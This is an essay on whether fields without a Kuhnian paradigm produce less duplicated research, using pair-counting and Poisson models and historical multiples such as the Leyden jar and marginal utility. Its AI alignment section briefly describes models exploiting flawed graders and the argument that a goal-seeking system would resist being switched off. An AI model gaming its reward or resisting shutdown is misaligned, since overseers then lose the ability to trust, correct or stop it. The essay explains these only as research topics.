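# Whether pre-paradigmatic fields produce less duplicable research

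## What counts as a pre-paradigmatic field and as a duplicated result

A pre-paradigmatic field is an area of research in which several schools compete and share no common set of problems, methods and standards. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) contrasted such fields with mature sciences, where researchers agree on the fundamentals and work on the details. Kuhn held that a mature science concentrates its members' attention on a small range of problems. Some people have inferred from this that researchers in a field without that common focus will seldom duplicate each other's results, so each contribution will be harder to replace.

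Whether someone else would soon duplicate a result matters to anyone deciding what to work on or fund. Suppose a chemist publishes a result in March, and a second laboratory, working independently, was on course to publish it in September. The chemist's work gives the world the result six months earlier. If nobody else would have found it for thirty years, the world gains thirty years of knowing it, plus whatever other people build on it in that time. Counterfactual impact is the usual name for this difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution. A contribution can have such impact even if breakthroughs are inevitable. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) holds that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs arrive, but not whether they do.

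It is hard to tell from the historical record how much earlier. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) pointed out that we ordinarily know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others were working on the same problem without solving it. Funders have long seen duplication as waste. Merton quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who complained in 1828 that isolated men of science risked repeating other people's experiments every day. He also describes an American office, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, meant to spare scientists the distress of finishing a manuscript only to learn that somebody else had done the work.

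### Paradigms and the fields that lack them

In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn defines normal science as "research firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a scientific community accepts for a time as the foundation for its further work. He calls such an achievement a paradigm if it is new enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* are two examples. Students learn a theory from a paradigm, along with how to apply the theory and use the instruments. Researchers then work out what the paradigm implies under new and stricter conditions, much as judges extend an accepted precedent.

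Most of that work is puzzle-solving. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, which has an assured solution and rules about what counts as solving it. The player must use all the pieces, turn their plain sides down and fit them together without forcing. A child who arranged some of the pieces into a prettier picture would not have solved the puzzle. A paradigm gives a science both the assurance of a solution and the rules. In the eighteenth century, physicists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation at small distances. In Kuhn's view, that would have meant defining a new puzzle and leaving the old one unsolved. Most kept to the rules, and in 1750 one of them found how to apply the existing laws successfully.

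One sympathetic reader found that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in at least twenty-two different ways in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn separated two main senses. The broader is the whole set of commitments that a group of specialists shares, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix", and the narrower is the concrete model solutions from which its members learn their trade, which he called "exemplars". The phrase "pre-paradigmatic field" requires the broader sense, in which a paradigm is the problems, methods, model solutions and standards of evidence that a research community takes for granted.

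Kuhn's example of a field without a paradigm is the study of light before Newton. From remote antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of the nature of light was generally accepted. One group thought light was particles coming off material bodies, another thought it was a modification of the medium between the body and the eye, and another explained it as an interaction between the medium and something the eye gives off. Each school emphasized the optical phenomena that its own theory explained best, and either explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. Kuhn says that because a writer on optics could not assume his readers shared any common beliefs, he had to rebuild the field from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which observations and experiments to base it on. In their books, these writers responded to rival schools as much as they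 studied nature. Kuhn insisted that they were scientists and that Newton drew on their contributions, but he judged the sum of their efforts to be "something less than science".

A field can therefore be pre-paradigmatic even if it is old and its researchers do good work. It can even have paradigms of a kind. In the postscript, Kuhn conceded that each competing school in an immature field shares the sorts of things he had called a paradigm. As the field matures, the kind of paradigm changes to one that identifies solvable puzzles and supplies clues to their solution. He also stressed that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners and only indirectly to a subject, and that such a group may have fewer than twenty-five members. One subject can therefore contain both a small group solving puzzles within its paradigm and other researchers who reject that group's premises.

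### Multiples, singletons and two kinds of duplication

Merton used the word "multiple" for a discovery that two or more scientists make independently. In 1961 he defined singletons as "discoveries made only once in the history of science" (quoted in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

A multiple can look like a singleton in the published record. When a researcher finds her half-finished result in someone else's paper and drops the project, only one publication exists, although the second discovery may have been only weeks away. Scientists call this being scooped, and older studies call it being "anticipated". Merton held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons.

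His term covers two quite different situations. In simultaneous duplication, two teams reach the same result at about the same time and neither has seen the other's. In unnoticed rediscovery, someone finds a result again, often years later and under another name, without knowing that anyone had found it before. (The idea of independence does some work here. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) also counts as simultaneous the case in which one author spreads a single breakthrough over several papers, and that is not a multiple in Merton's sense.)

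A theorem from algebra illustrates both simultaneous duplication and later rediscovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) recounts that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved the theorem, which concerns the symmetric group (all the ways of rearranging a set of objects), in 1979. Most of it was already in a treatise that Camille Jordan had published in 1870, so they had also unknowingly rediscovered Jordan's work. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggested that the theorem had been neglected because it was not of much use until another large piece of mathematics was in place, and nobody thought it worth pursuing.

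Simultaneous duplication requires two teams working on the same problem at the same time, while unnoticed rediscovery requires only that a later researcher hasn't come across the earlier work. The two researchers in a rediscovery may be a century apart and use different vocabularies. A field whose members scatter over many problems and seldom read one another could therefore have very few simultaneous duplications but many unnoticed rediscoveries. Anyone who asks whether pre-paradigmatic fields duplicate less has to specify which kind they mean, because a single "rate of duplication" would combine the two.

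Deliberate replication is different because the replicator already knows the earlier result and repeats the work to check or improve it. Kuhn cites a review of some two dozen measurements of the gravitational constant between 1741 and 1901. Physicists kept measuring it because it was so central to their theory that a better value was worth the effort, and Kuhn notes that some scientists have made great reputations by redetermining a known sort of fact more precisely. We can use a count of replications to judge how thoroughly a field checks its results, but it is weak evidence of how soon someone else would have found them.

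### When two results are the same

Counting multiples requires deciding whether two results are the same, and in some fields that decision is nearly mechanical. Biologists deposit protein structures in an archive called the Protein Data Bank, and Li and colleagues use a dataset that counts two entries as the same discovery if their similarity score is above 50 percent.

In other cases, a community has to reason its way to a standard. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consists of two fluids, rather than the one in Benjamin Franklin's theory. Electricians, as they called themselves, stayed divided over this for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions and that the versions were therefore equivalent. Kuhn attributes this conclusion to the paradigm, arguing that Franklin's achievement had united the profession enough for its members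 to agree on what would and would not make a difference.

Even in mathematics, there is some room for judgment about whether two results are the same. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula can be true, is NP-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found what Whitty calls "something roughly equivalent" at about the same time.

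Li and colleagues propose a looser standard for science at large, functional equivalence, which independent papers meet when they build on the same idea to address similar problems. One of their examples is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who in 1936 and 1937 each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Church with a formal notation called the lambda calculus and Turing with an imaginary computing machine. *Displacing Science* (2024) describes these as fundamentally different concepts that serve the same purpose, and distinguishes them from variations of one concept presented differently, such as John von Neumann's and John Nash's versions of game theory. Church and Turing's work therefore counts as one discovery if judged by its purpose and two if judged by its method.

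To apply their standard to millions of papers, Li and colleagues use citations. For any given paper, let A be the number of later papers that cite it and none of its references, B the number that cite both it and its references, and C the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is then

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

and runs from −1 to 1. A high value suggests that later authors have stopped going back to the older work. When several papers each displace the same most-cited reference, Li and colleagues treat them as one multiple. The method is at the mercy of citation habits. As *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* points out, one missing citation can swing the index from −1 to 1. And if one co-discoverer cites the other, later papers that cite both will make the discovery look like a continuation of older work. The method also presupposes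 a common reference to displace. Authors who each start from their own foundations, like the early writers on optics, may not have one.

A field without a paradigm may have no agreed way of telling whether two results are the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, Kuhn thought that a new paradigm and the one it replaces have no common measure, and that scientists who carry old terms over into the new paradigm give them new meanings. Kuhn was writing about successive paradigms, but competing schools plausibly have the same trouble. The political theorist Gaetano Mosca complained for more than thirty-five years that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his theory of the "political class" and renamed it with the more popular word "elite". Merton reports that Mosca thought such a charge was hard to prove because, in the social sciences, the concept matters more than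 the form, and a writer can always reproduce a concept in different words.

Mosca was worried about theft, but changed words hide honest duplication just as well. Two theorists can reach the same idea under different names, and nobody may be able to establish that it is the same. A reader can also count a multiple that never happened, because two people used the same word for different things. If a pre-paradigmatic field has few known multiples, its members may seldom duplicate each other, or they may do so often and be unable to tell.

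### AI alignment

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, is one current field to which people apply the argument. Developers train a modern language model on a great deal of text instead of writing rules for its behavior. They then adjust it by rewarding outputs that score well on a measure that only approximates what they want. The model can learn to score well in ways nobody intended, and people may not notice, especially when it does long pieces of work on its own. Whether alignment research is pre-paradigmatic is debatable.

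Conceptual alignment work defines or reasons about this problem without experiments on models. A familiar example is the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because once it is off it can no longer pursue that goal. The argument does not depend on the details of any particular system, and a person can work it out with pencil and paper.

Empirical alignment work tests claims by running experiments on trained models. Researchers might train a model using an automatic grader with a known flaw, count how often the model exploits the flaw instead of doing the task, and compare it with a model trained on a repaired grader. If a second laboratory independently ran a similar experiment, the two teams could compare their setups and numbers. But if two people independently wrote down the shutdown argument, one in the mathematics of decision theory and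 the other in plain prose, a reader would have to judge whether they had made the same point.

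## The argument from Kuhn and a simple model of it

In the last sentence of *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, the sixth chapter of his book, Kuhn writes that important novelties often emerge "simultaneously from several laboratories". He takes this as "an index both to the strongly traditional nature of normal science" and to how well the tradition prepares the way for its own change.

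This may look odd, since normal science doesn't aim at novelty. Kuhn argues that scientists build special apparatus mainly for jobs they already anticipate, and that only someone who knows precisely what to expect can see that something has gone wrong. Laboratories that share a paradigm have much the same apparatus and expect much the same readings, so several of them can notice when the readings differ from what they expected.

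X-rays, for example, would probably have been discovered soon even if Wilhelm Roentgen had missed them. In 1895 he interrupted an ordinary study of cathode rays because a coated screen some distance from his shielded apparatus was glowing unexpectedly. Many European laboratories had cathode ray equipment by then, and Kuhn infers that other experimenters must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. At least one had seen the glow but did not recognize its significance. William Crookes was also on the track of the discovery, after finding that his photographic plates had fogged for no apparent reason.

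Laboratories that use the same procedures can also make the same mistakes. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested the gas we now call oxygen by a standard method. They mixed two volumes of it with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Both got a residue close to the one ordinary air leaves, and both concluded that the gas was a form of air.

Oxygen fits Kuhn's remark less neatly in another respect. At least three men (Priestley, Lavoisier and the Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele) have a legitimate claim to the discovery, although Lavoisier may have had hints from Priestley. Yet chemistry was in crisis in the early 1770s. Its paradigm was the theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, and Kuhn says there were almost as many versions of this theory as there were chemists studying gases. He compares their research to that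 of the competing schools in a field without a paradigm. But these chemists still shared ways of collecting and testing gases, which was apparently enough for several of them to discover the same gas within a few years.

### The converse

The claim that fields without a paradigm have fewer multiples is an inference from Kuhn's remark, not something he wrote. Whether the inference is a good one depends on how strictly we read the word "index". A fever is evidence of influenza only because fevers are more common in people who have influenza than in people who don't. In the same way, multiples can be evidence of a strong tradition only if they are more common where the tradition is strong. On that reading the inference holds, though it doesn't tell us how large the difference is. But Kuhn did not compare rates. He explained how a paradigm could produce multiples, and other things may produce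 them as well.

The physicist Michael Nielsen comes close to stating the converse when he compares early and late adopters of a research field. He thinks early adopters can play with fundamental questions without much background and needn't worry so much about being scooped. But he is writing about new fields, and a field can go without a paradigm for two thousand years, as optics did. New fields also tend to have few people in them, which would make scooping rare whether or not those people agreed on anything.

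The post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* advises researchers who want high counterfactual impact to learn from discoveries that nobody else was close to making, rather than from those that several people made independently. Anyone who accepts both this advice and the converse has a reason to prefer pre-paradigmatic fields. The advice would apply equally well within a mature science.

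Merton left open whether multiples are about as frequent in the social and psychological sciences as in the physical and life sciences. He wrote that similar rates would point to a similarity between the fields, and different rates to differences. Kuhn doubted that much of social science had yet acquired a paradigm.

### Shared problems, methods and standards

Researchers can duplicate each other's work simultaneously only if they share a problem, so the argument for the converse begins with how they choose problems. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn says that without a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on a subject are likely to seem equally relevant, and early fact-gathering is close to random. With Franklin's paradigm, electricians could tell which experiments were worth doing and which were not, because they concerned side effects or phenomena too complex to be useful. They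 no longer had to study every electrical phenomenon and could study a few in great detail, with equipment designed for the task.

The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton described a related property, codification, in 1972. A field is highly codified if its members have condensed their empirical knowledge into a compact set of connected theories. Zuckerman and Merton used the idea to explain why a scientist's age might matter more in some disciplines than in others, but it also bears on duplication. If a few equations summarize a field's knowledge, anyone who has learned them can work out where they have not yet been tried, and two people who do this separately will often find the same gap. In a less codified field, a researcher's sense of what is missing depends more on what she happens to have read.

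Shared methods make it more likely that two teams working on the same problem will both solve it, and in the same way. Methods also affect which problems people choose. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, point out that scientists with a new method sensibly apply it to the most suitable cases first, so a field that consolidates around one method uses up those cases quickly. Everyone who has learned the method can see which cases they are. Their example is early artificial intelligence research, where programs that manipulate symbols by strict rules dominated for decades. Chess and theorem proving suited these programs very well, and the early successes drew interest and money away from neural networks.

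Randall Collins, another sociologist, gives methods an even larger role. He argued in 1994 that the natural sciences became "rapid-discovery" sciences because each generation of researchers inherits and modifies its predecessors' equipment, and the modified equipment reliably produces new phenomena. Consensus follows because scientists gain more prestige from moving on to the next discovery than from disputing the last one. Collins thought the social sciences did empirical research but lacked such a line of equipment. If he is right, researchers in a field could begin to duplicate each other's work often as soon as they acquire the same instruments, even if they still disagree about theory, as was roughly the case for the chemists who discovered oxygen.

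When two teams share standards of evidence, both know when they have finished. Without shared standards, one team may publish an argument that the other would regard as a sketch, and readers may not agree that either has solved anything. Richard Whitley, who compared how different sciences are organized, used the term "task uncertainty" for how hard it is to predict what research will produce and what the results will be worth. He separated uncertainty about techniques and the interpretation of results from uncertainty about which problems matter. Two teams are most likely to duplicate each other when both kinds are low. If colleagues agree that a problem is important but have no reliable technique, many people may work on it for years without producing a result to duplicate.

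Duede and Evans hold that a discipline can't exist without some agreement on problems, methods and standards of justification, and that this agreement makes its members' investigations less independent. They are concerned with replication. If two laboratories share assumptions, techniques and data, the second laboratory's agreement with the first is weaker evidence that the result is true. The same applies to multiples. For example, Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about their gas because they had used the same test, which misled them both.

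### Counting pairs

The part of the argument that concerns problem choice is simple enough to put into numbers. Suppose that N researchers each choose one problem, independently of each other, and that each of them chooses problem i with probability pᵢ. Two given researchers both choose problem i with probability pᵢ². To get the probability that they choose the same problem, whichever it is, we add these up over all the problems:

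H = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

This sum of squared shares measures the concentration of problem choice. (Economists apply the same sum to firms' market shares.) It equals 1 if everyone works on a single problem and 1/M if the researchers spread themselves evenly over M problems. Since N researchers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs working on the same problem is

E = N(N − 1)/2 × H.

With 100 researchers there are 4,950 pairs. If the researchers spread evenly over 500 problems, H is 1/500 and about 10 pairs share a problem. If a paradigm narrows the list to 50 problems, the number of pairs rises to 99. With 500 researchers and 500 problems, about 250 pairs share a problem.

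| Researchers | Problems | Expected pairs on the same problem | Expected rivals per researcher | Chance of at least one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 2.0 | 86% |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 1.0 | 63% |

Cutting the list of problems to a tenth of its length multiplies the number of pairs of researchers working on the same problem by ten. Having five times as many researchers multiplies it by about 25, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of researchers. A large field without a paradigm can therefore contain more duplicated effort than a small field with one. A growing field, as AI alignment research has been, may also duplicate more work each year even if its members' level of agreement stays the same.

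A funder worried about total waste would look at the number of pairs. Someone deciding what to work on should care more about her expected number of rivals, which is (N − 1) × H and grows only in proportion to the size of the field. The 500 researchers with 500 problems are still better off on this measure than the 100 with 50, with about one expected rival each instead of two. Their field would have to grow to about 990 people before they had as many expected rivals. A large enough field can therefore have as much duplication as a smaller one with a paradigm, but it has to be much larger to match it in rivals per researcher than in total pairs.

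### Crowding without a paradigm

The calculations so far assume, without good reason, that researchers without a paradigm spread themselves evenly across problems. Suppose instead that each of 100 researchers has a one-in-five chance of taking up the same fashionable problem and otherwise chooses evenly among 499 others. The expected number of pairs working on the same problem is about 204, twice as many as in the field with only 50 problems, and 198 of them are on the fashionable one. This can happen without agreed methods or standards, as long as researchers have read the same essay or have the same hunch about what matters. A researcher who works on anything else has only about 0.16 expected rivals, so the duplication rate for the whole field would greatly overstate her own risk.

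Competing schools can have a similar effect. A field might have five schools of 20 people, each working on 10 problems that the other schools ignore. Of the 190 pairs of people within each school, 19 would share a problem, which makes 95 pairs across the field. That is almost the same as the 99 pairs in a united field of 100 people with 50 problems, even though the schools do not agree on which problems matter. The electricians who thought of electricity as a fluid were such a school, and at least two investigators independently produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, in the early 1740s.

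Kuhn's account of immature fields suggests further sources of crowding. He calls early fact-gathering nearly random, but adds that researchers with no reason to seek out obscure facts usually restrict themselves to those that are ready to hand. These will tend to be the same facts for everyone. He also says that Franklin's paradigm ended a "constant reiteration of fundamentals" in the debates between schools of electricians. Most electricians read each other's work, so they would often have known they were repeating each other, but writers who each feel obliged to start from first principles have many opportunities to make the same basic points.

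Pressure from outside a field can focus attention as well. Merton thought discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem. He accepted that social needs, developments within the science, or both could direct investigators to it. An epidemic or a war can put hundreds of people to work on one question before they agree on how to answer it. Shared tools can also focus attention. Duede and Evans warn that when researchers make their code and data freely available, the early versions that perform best can quickly become standards and crowd out equally promising alternatives.

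Scientists in mature fields don't spread their effort evenly either. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network of chemicals from nearly 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of published links repeated links already in the network. Yet possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008, and the preference for known links grew over the period. But many of the possible new links must be physically impossible or pointless, and failed attempts at new links would not have been published. A repeated link also isn't a duplicated result, since two articles can report different facts about the same two chemicals. The study is therefore better evidence of how scientists choose topics than of how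 often they duplicate results. It suggests that the number of available problems is a poor guide to how many people will work on the same one.

Foster and colleagues trace this caution partly to careers. Articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, against 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for those introducing a new chemical. Someone who wanted only to maximize expected citations would do at least as well with a project on a new link if it were at least 76 percent as likely to succeed as a repeat. Foster and colleagues doubt that the odds are that good. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field also need publications and jobs, so they too may crowd onto topics their colleagues already recognize.

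The model assumes that people choose problems independently, but real researchers watch each other, and a problem worth attempting alone may not be worth attempting against several strong rivals. Some people will avoid a crowded problem, which lowers the number of pairs. They need to know what others are working on to do this, and they usually know more in a close-knit field with frequent meetings and fast publication. A paradigm may therefore help researchers avoid some of the duplication it causes by drawing them to the same problems.

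### Success and recognition

Two people working on the same problem are not yet a multiple. Both have to solve it, and someone has to recognize that their solutions match. If each researcher succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and people recognize a match with probability r, the expected number of recorded pairs is

N(N − 1)/2 × H × s² × r.

Shared methods should raise s and shared standards should raise r, so a paradigm can increase the number of recorded multiples in both of these ways as well as by concentrating researchers on fewer problems. As a made-up example, suppose s is 0.3 and r is 0.9 in the field of 100 researchers and 50 problems, which gives about 8 recorded pairs. If s is 0.1 and r is 0.3 in the field of 100 researchers and 500 problems, there are 0.03 recorded pairs. A historian would then find roughly 270 times as many multiples in the first field.

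That ratio greatly exaggerates how much harder it is to replace a contribution in the scattered field. If a researcher has solved a problem, how replaceable she is depends on how many others would also have solved it. The expected number is (N − 1) × H × s. The recognition factor drops out because a rival who solves the problem makes her replaceable whether or not anybody notices the match. Her own chance of success drops out because she has already succeeded. The expected number is about 0.6 in the field with 50 problems and 0.02 in the field with 500, a ratio of 30. That difference would still matter a great deal to someone choosing between the fields, but it is a ninth of the ratio that the historical record would suggest.

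The recognition factor is a practical problem even in well-organized sciences. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy discusses an algorithmically compiled database of twin discoveries in biomedicine. The twin papers have similar texts and close publication dates, and journals frequently printed them back to back. But the algorithm can only identify a simultaneous discovery if the articles have the right mix of characteristics, so Clancy considers the database a poor guide to how often independent discovery happens. Such an algorithm would probably miss a discovery made by two theorists who used different vocabularies.

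The formula has a serious omission. It ignores timing, so it doesn't account for teams that drop their projects after being scooped. This should happen more often where news spreads fast, so a field whose members publish quickly and read each other closely could have many rival teams per problem but relatively few completed duplications.

### Poisson models of multiples

Probability models of multiples have existed since the 1960s, when the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that their frequency might follow a Poisson distribution. This distribution describes how often an event happens when there are many opportunities for it and each is unlikely to succeed. If λ is the average number of people who make a given discovery, the probability that exactly k people make it is

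P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If 500 researchers are each equally likely to choose any of 500 problems, and for simplicity all of them succeed, then λ is 1. About 184 problems go unsolved, 184 have one solver, 92 have two and 40 have three or more. The expected number of pairs is 250, as before, but the Poisson model also gives the number of problems that nobody solves.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own publications, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes a 1978 test of the idea. He found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in two historical lists of multiples, Merton's and an earlier one by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. He concluded that the lists may greatly understate the number of multiples, especially those with few discoverers, and that many possible discoveries must never be made. In the example with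 λ equal to 1, more than a quarter of the problems have two or more solvers and more than a third have none. A long list of multiples therefore doesn't establish that discoveries are inevitable, because chance could still play a large part in what a science discovers.

In 1979 Simonton compared three explanations of multiples: chance, individual genius and the zeitgeist, meaning the intellectual and social conditions of the time. In data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist. This doesn't necessarily count against Kuhn, even though a paradigm is part of the zeitgeist, because a good Poisson fit shows only how discoveries are distributed around their average, not why the average is what it is. A mature science and a scattered field could both fit the curve, with a much higher λ in the mature science.

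Critics have attacked two assumptions of the simple Poisson model. The first is that one discovery has no effect on the chance of another. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that scientists communicate, so news of one success makes further independent successes less likely, and they proposed a version of the model that allows for this. The second assumption is that λ is the same for every discovery. Li and colleagues report that the numbers of co-discoverers have a long tail, with more large multiples than a Poisson distribution would produce, even in Merton's list, which Simonton had found to be nearly Poisson. They may disagree partly because there are few large multiples to compare, since most entries in such lists have only two or three discoverers.

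Unequal values of λ would produce a tail of this kind. If λ is 5.5 for 50 of the 500 problems and 0.5 for the other 450, the average is still one solver per problem, but about 32 problems have five or more solvers, compared with about 2 when λ is the same for all. We can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether a paradigm or a fashion directed many researchers to those 50 problems, or whether the problems were simply ripe, in the sense that anyone who tried them was likely to succeed.

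It can't settle the argument about communication either. Later computer simulations allowed for communication of both successes and failures, exhaustion of possible discoveries, and differences in the chance of success, and all produced the same distribution of multiples by number of discoverers. They differed in how many discoveries nobody makes, but a list of past discoveries doesn't include those.

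## Historical cases from fields without a paradigm

One of Kuhn's examples of a field without a paradigm is the study of electricity in the early 1740s. *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* describes several competing theories, each derived from phenomena that were fairly easy to produce. None of them accounted very well for the full range of electrical effects. Yet the Leyden jar, one of the best-known discoveries of the century, was discovered twice in about three months, once near the Baltic coast and once in Holland. We would expect such duplication to be rare if fields without a paradigm produced less duplicable research.

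### The Leyden jar

On 11 October 1745 Ewald von Kleist, dean of the cathedral chapter at Cammin in Pomerania, charged a small glass vessel of liquid that he held in one hand. When he touched the conductor with his other hand, he got a violent shock. He had made the first device for storing electric charge. *Kleist vs. Musschenbroek* (Sawicki, 2018) reports that he described the experiment in letters to Berlin on 4 November and to a scientific society in Danzig on 28 November. In January 1746 Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who experimented for pleasure, got the same kind of shock in the Leiden laboratory of the physicist Pieter van Musschenbroek. Musschenbroek tried it on himself and wrote to Paris about it on 20 January.

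The Leiden group may have heard of Kleist's experiment. Kleist had studied in Leiden, and Chemistry World's *The shocking start to the electrical age* raises the possibility that he also wrote to friends there. Sawicki, however, mentions letters to Prussia, Saxony and Poland, and treats the two discoveries as independent. Even if a letter did reach Leiden, it may not have helped much. Kleist did not tell his correspondents to hold the bottle while charging it, because he didn't realize that this mattered, according to Linda Hall Library's *Ewald Jurgen von Kleist*. The Danzig society tried the experiment at once but succeeded only on 5 March 1746, after more letters. Sawicki thinks the main difficulty was that the experiment contradicted what electricians believed. They normally insulated whatever they wanted to charge, so they would have expected a bottle held by someone standing on the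 floor to lose its charge.

Kleist and Musschenbroek were both following up the work of Georg Matthias Bose, a German showman and experimenter who drew sparks from electrified water. They had similar machines, and anyone who thought of electricity as a fluid might well try to put it in a bottle. That was enough to lead them to the same experiment without any agreement on how electricity worked.

Kleist and Cunaeus discovered the same effect, but neither understood it. Electricians still had to learn that the jar needs a conducting layer on the outside as well as the inside (the experimenter's hand had been serving as the outer one) and that the charge is not really stored in the liquid. Kuhn therefore thinks it is impossible to say exactly when the discovery was complete. Franklin did many of the later experiments, which led to the theory that became the first full paradigm for electricity.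 Historians can easily tell that Kleist and Cunaeus had the same result, because both held a bottle and got a shock. If the two had instead published theories of why it happened, a historian might have had trouble matching them.

Even so, many later writers overlooked the duplicate discovery. The French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet named the experiment after Leiden, and he continued to leave Kleist out after the Danzig society told him about the earlier work. Sawicki checked 117 publications that give some history of the discovery and found only six without errors. Ten of the 117 are French texts. Four of these mention Kleist, and a reader of the other six would have thought the Leyden jar was discovered only once.

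The study of electricity had no paradigm when Kleist discovered the Leyden jar, yet his discovery was almost entirely replaceable. Without him, the jar would still have been discovered in Leiden about three months later. The rest of Europe would have learned of it hardly any later, because the news spread from Leiden.

### Energy conservation

Energy conservation, the principle that energy can change form but never appears or disappears, is a more awkward test case because its discoverers worked in several fields, some of which were mature. *Scientific and Technical Understanding of Energy*, an encyclopedia article, lists a physician who had served on a Dutch ship (Robert Mayer, 1842), a Manchester brewer turned physicist (James Joule, 1843), a Copenhagen engineer (Ludwig Colding, 1843) and a surgeon in the Prussian army (Hermann von Helmholtz, 1847). In a 1959 essay, Kuhn added eight others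 and presented all twelve as an example of simultaneous discovery.

The discovery of energy conservation was simultaneous only in a loose sense, since Bowler and Morus (2020) date it from the mid-1820s to the mid-1850s. They report that Kuhn explained it by three things many European scientists shared: an interest in engines, knowledge of processes that convert one natural power into another (a battery, for example, turns chemical action into electric current), and a philosophy that looked for unity in nature. These influences crossed the boundaries between specialties, but they did not amount to a shared set of problems and standards.

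Kuhn doubted that his twelve pioneers had found the same thing. In a passage that Whitty quotes, he describes the episode as the "rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" from which others soon put the theory of energy conservation together, rather than a true simultaneous discovery. Joule measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. William Grove, another of the twelve, was concerned with how natural forces turn into one another, which is a much vaguer idea. A list limited to people who stated the general law would be far shorter than Kuhn's.

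Their independence is also in doubt. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper given at a history of science conference in July 2026, expands the list from 12 people to 20 and concludes that virtually all of them either had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians have recognized. Some of the pioneers also had a common stimulus. The chemist Justus von Liebig wrote a confused criticism of the idea that living things run on a special vital force, and this prompted both Mayer and Helmholtz to ask where organisms get their heat and ability to do work.

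The episode therefore looks like something between a multiple discovery and a slow, scattered exchange of ideas. The people involved converged loosely and over decades, which is roughly what Kuhn's argument would lead us to expect without a common research program. Still, loose convergence may be enough to make each of them replaceable. Without Mayer, physicists would have had the work of Joule and Colding a year later and could have built the theory from it, even though neither man wrote the same paper as Mayer.

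### Marginal utility

The longest list of cases comes from economics, which has a reputation for quarreling schools. The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans collected dozens of multiple discoveries in the subject and concluded in *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie* (Multiple Discoveries in Economic Theory, 1992) that they are overwhelmingly common. His best-known example is a rule about how people spend their money.

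People have always known that a second loaf of bread is worth less to a hungry person than the first. Niehans regards this as everyday wisdom that anyone can rediscover for free, and he doesn't count it as a discovery. For centuries, however, economists failed to turn it into an explanation of prices. The missing step was to see that a person gets the most out of an income by dividing it so that the last coin spent on each good brings the same satisfaction. If the last coin spent on bread brings more than the last coin spent on wine, she should buy more bread and less wine. In symbols, if u₁ and u₂ are the extra satisfaction from one more unit of each good and p₁ and p₂ are the prices, she should buy until

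u₁/p₁ = u₂/p₂.

Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a former junior official in Prussia, published this rule in 1854, but none of his few readers used it. William Stanley Jevons found it again in England in 1871, and Léon Walras found it a third time in Lausanne in 1874, with help from the mathematician Paul Piccard. Jevons and Walras learned of each other's work in 1874. Neither knew about Gossen until his book was rediscovered in 1878, and both then acknowledged that he had been first.

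Jevons published 17 years after Gossen, which makes this an unnoticed rediscovery, while Jevons and Walras, three years apart, come closer to simultaneous duplication. Niehans blames the neglect of Gossen on bad presentation, since the book had no chapters or table of contents and its numerical examples were tedious. George Stigler, an economist who also studied how economics worked as a science, argues instead that a science accepts ideas only when they fit its current state (quoted in Diamond 2005, *Measurement, incentives and constraints in Stigler's economics of science*). Gossen wrote when the historical school, which distrusted abstract theory, dominated German economics. Stigler's explanation is closer to Kuhn's thinking, and it implies that a clearer book would also have failed.

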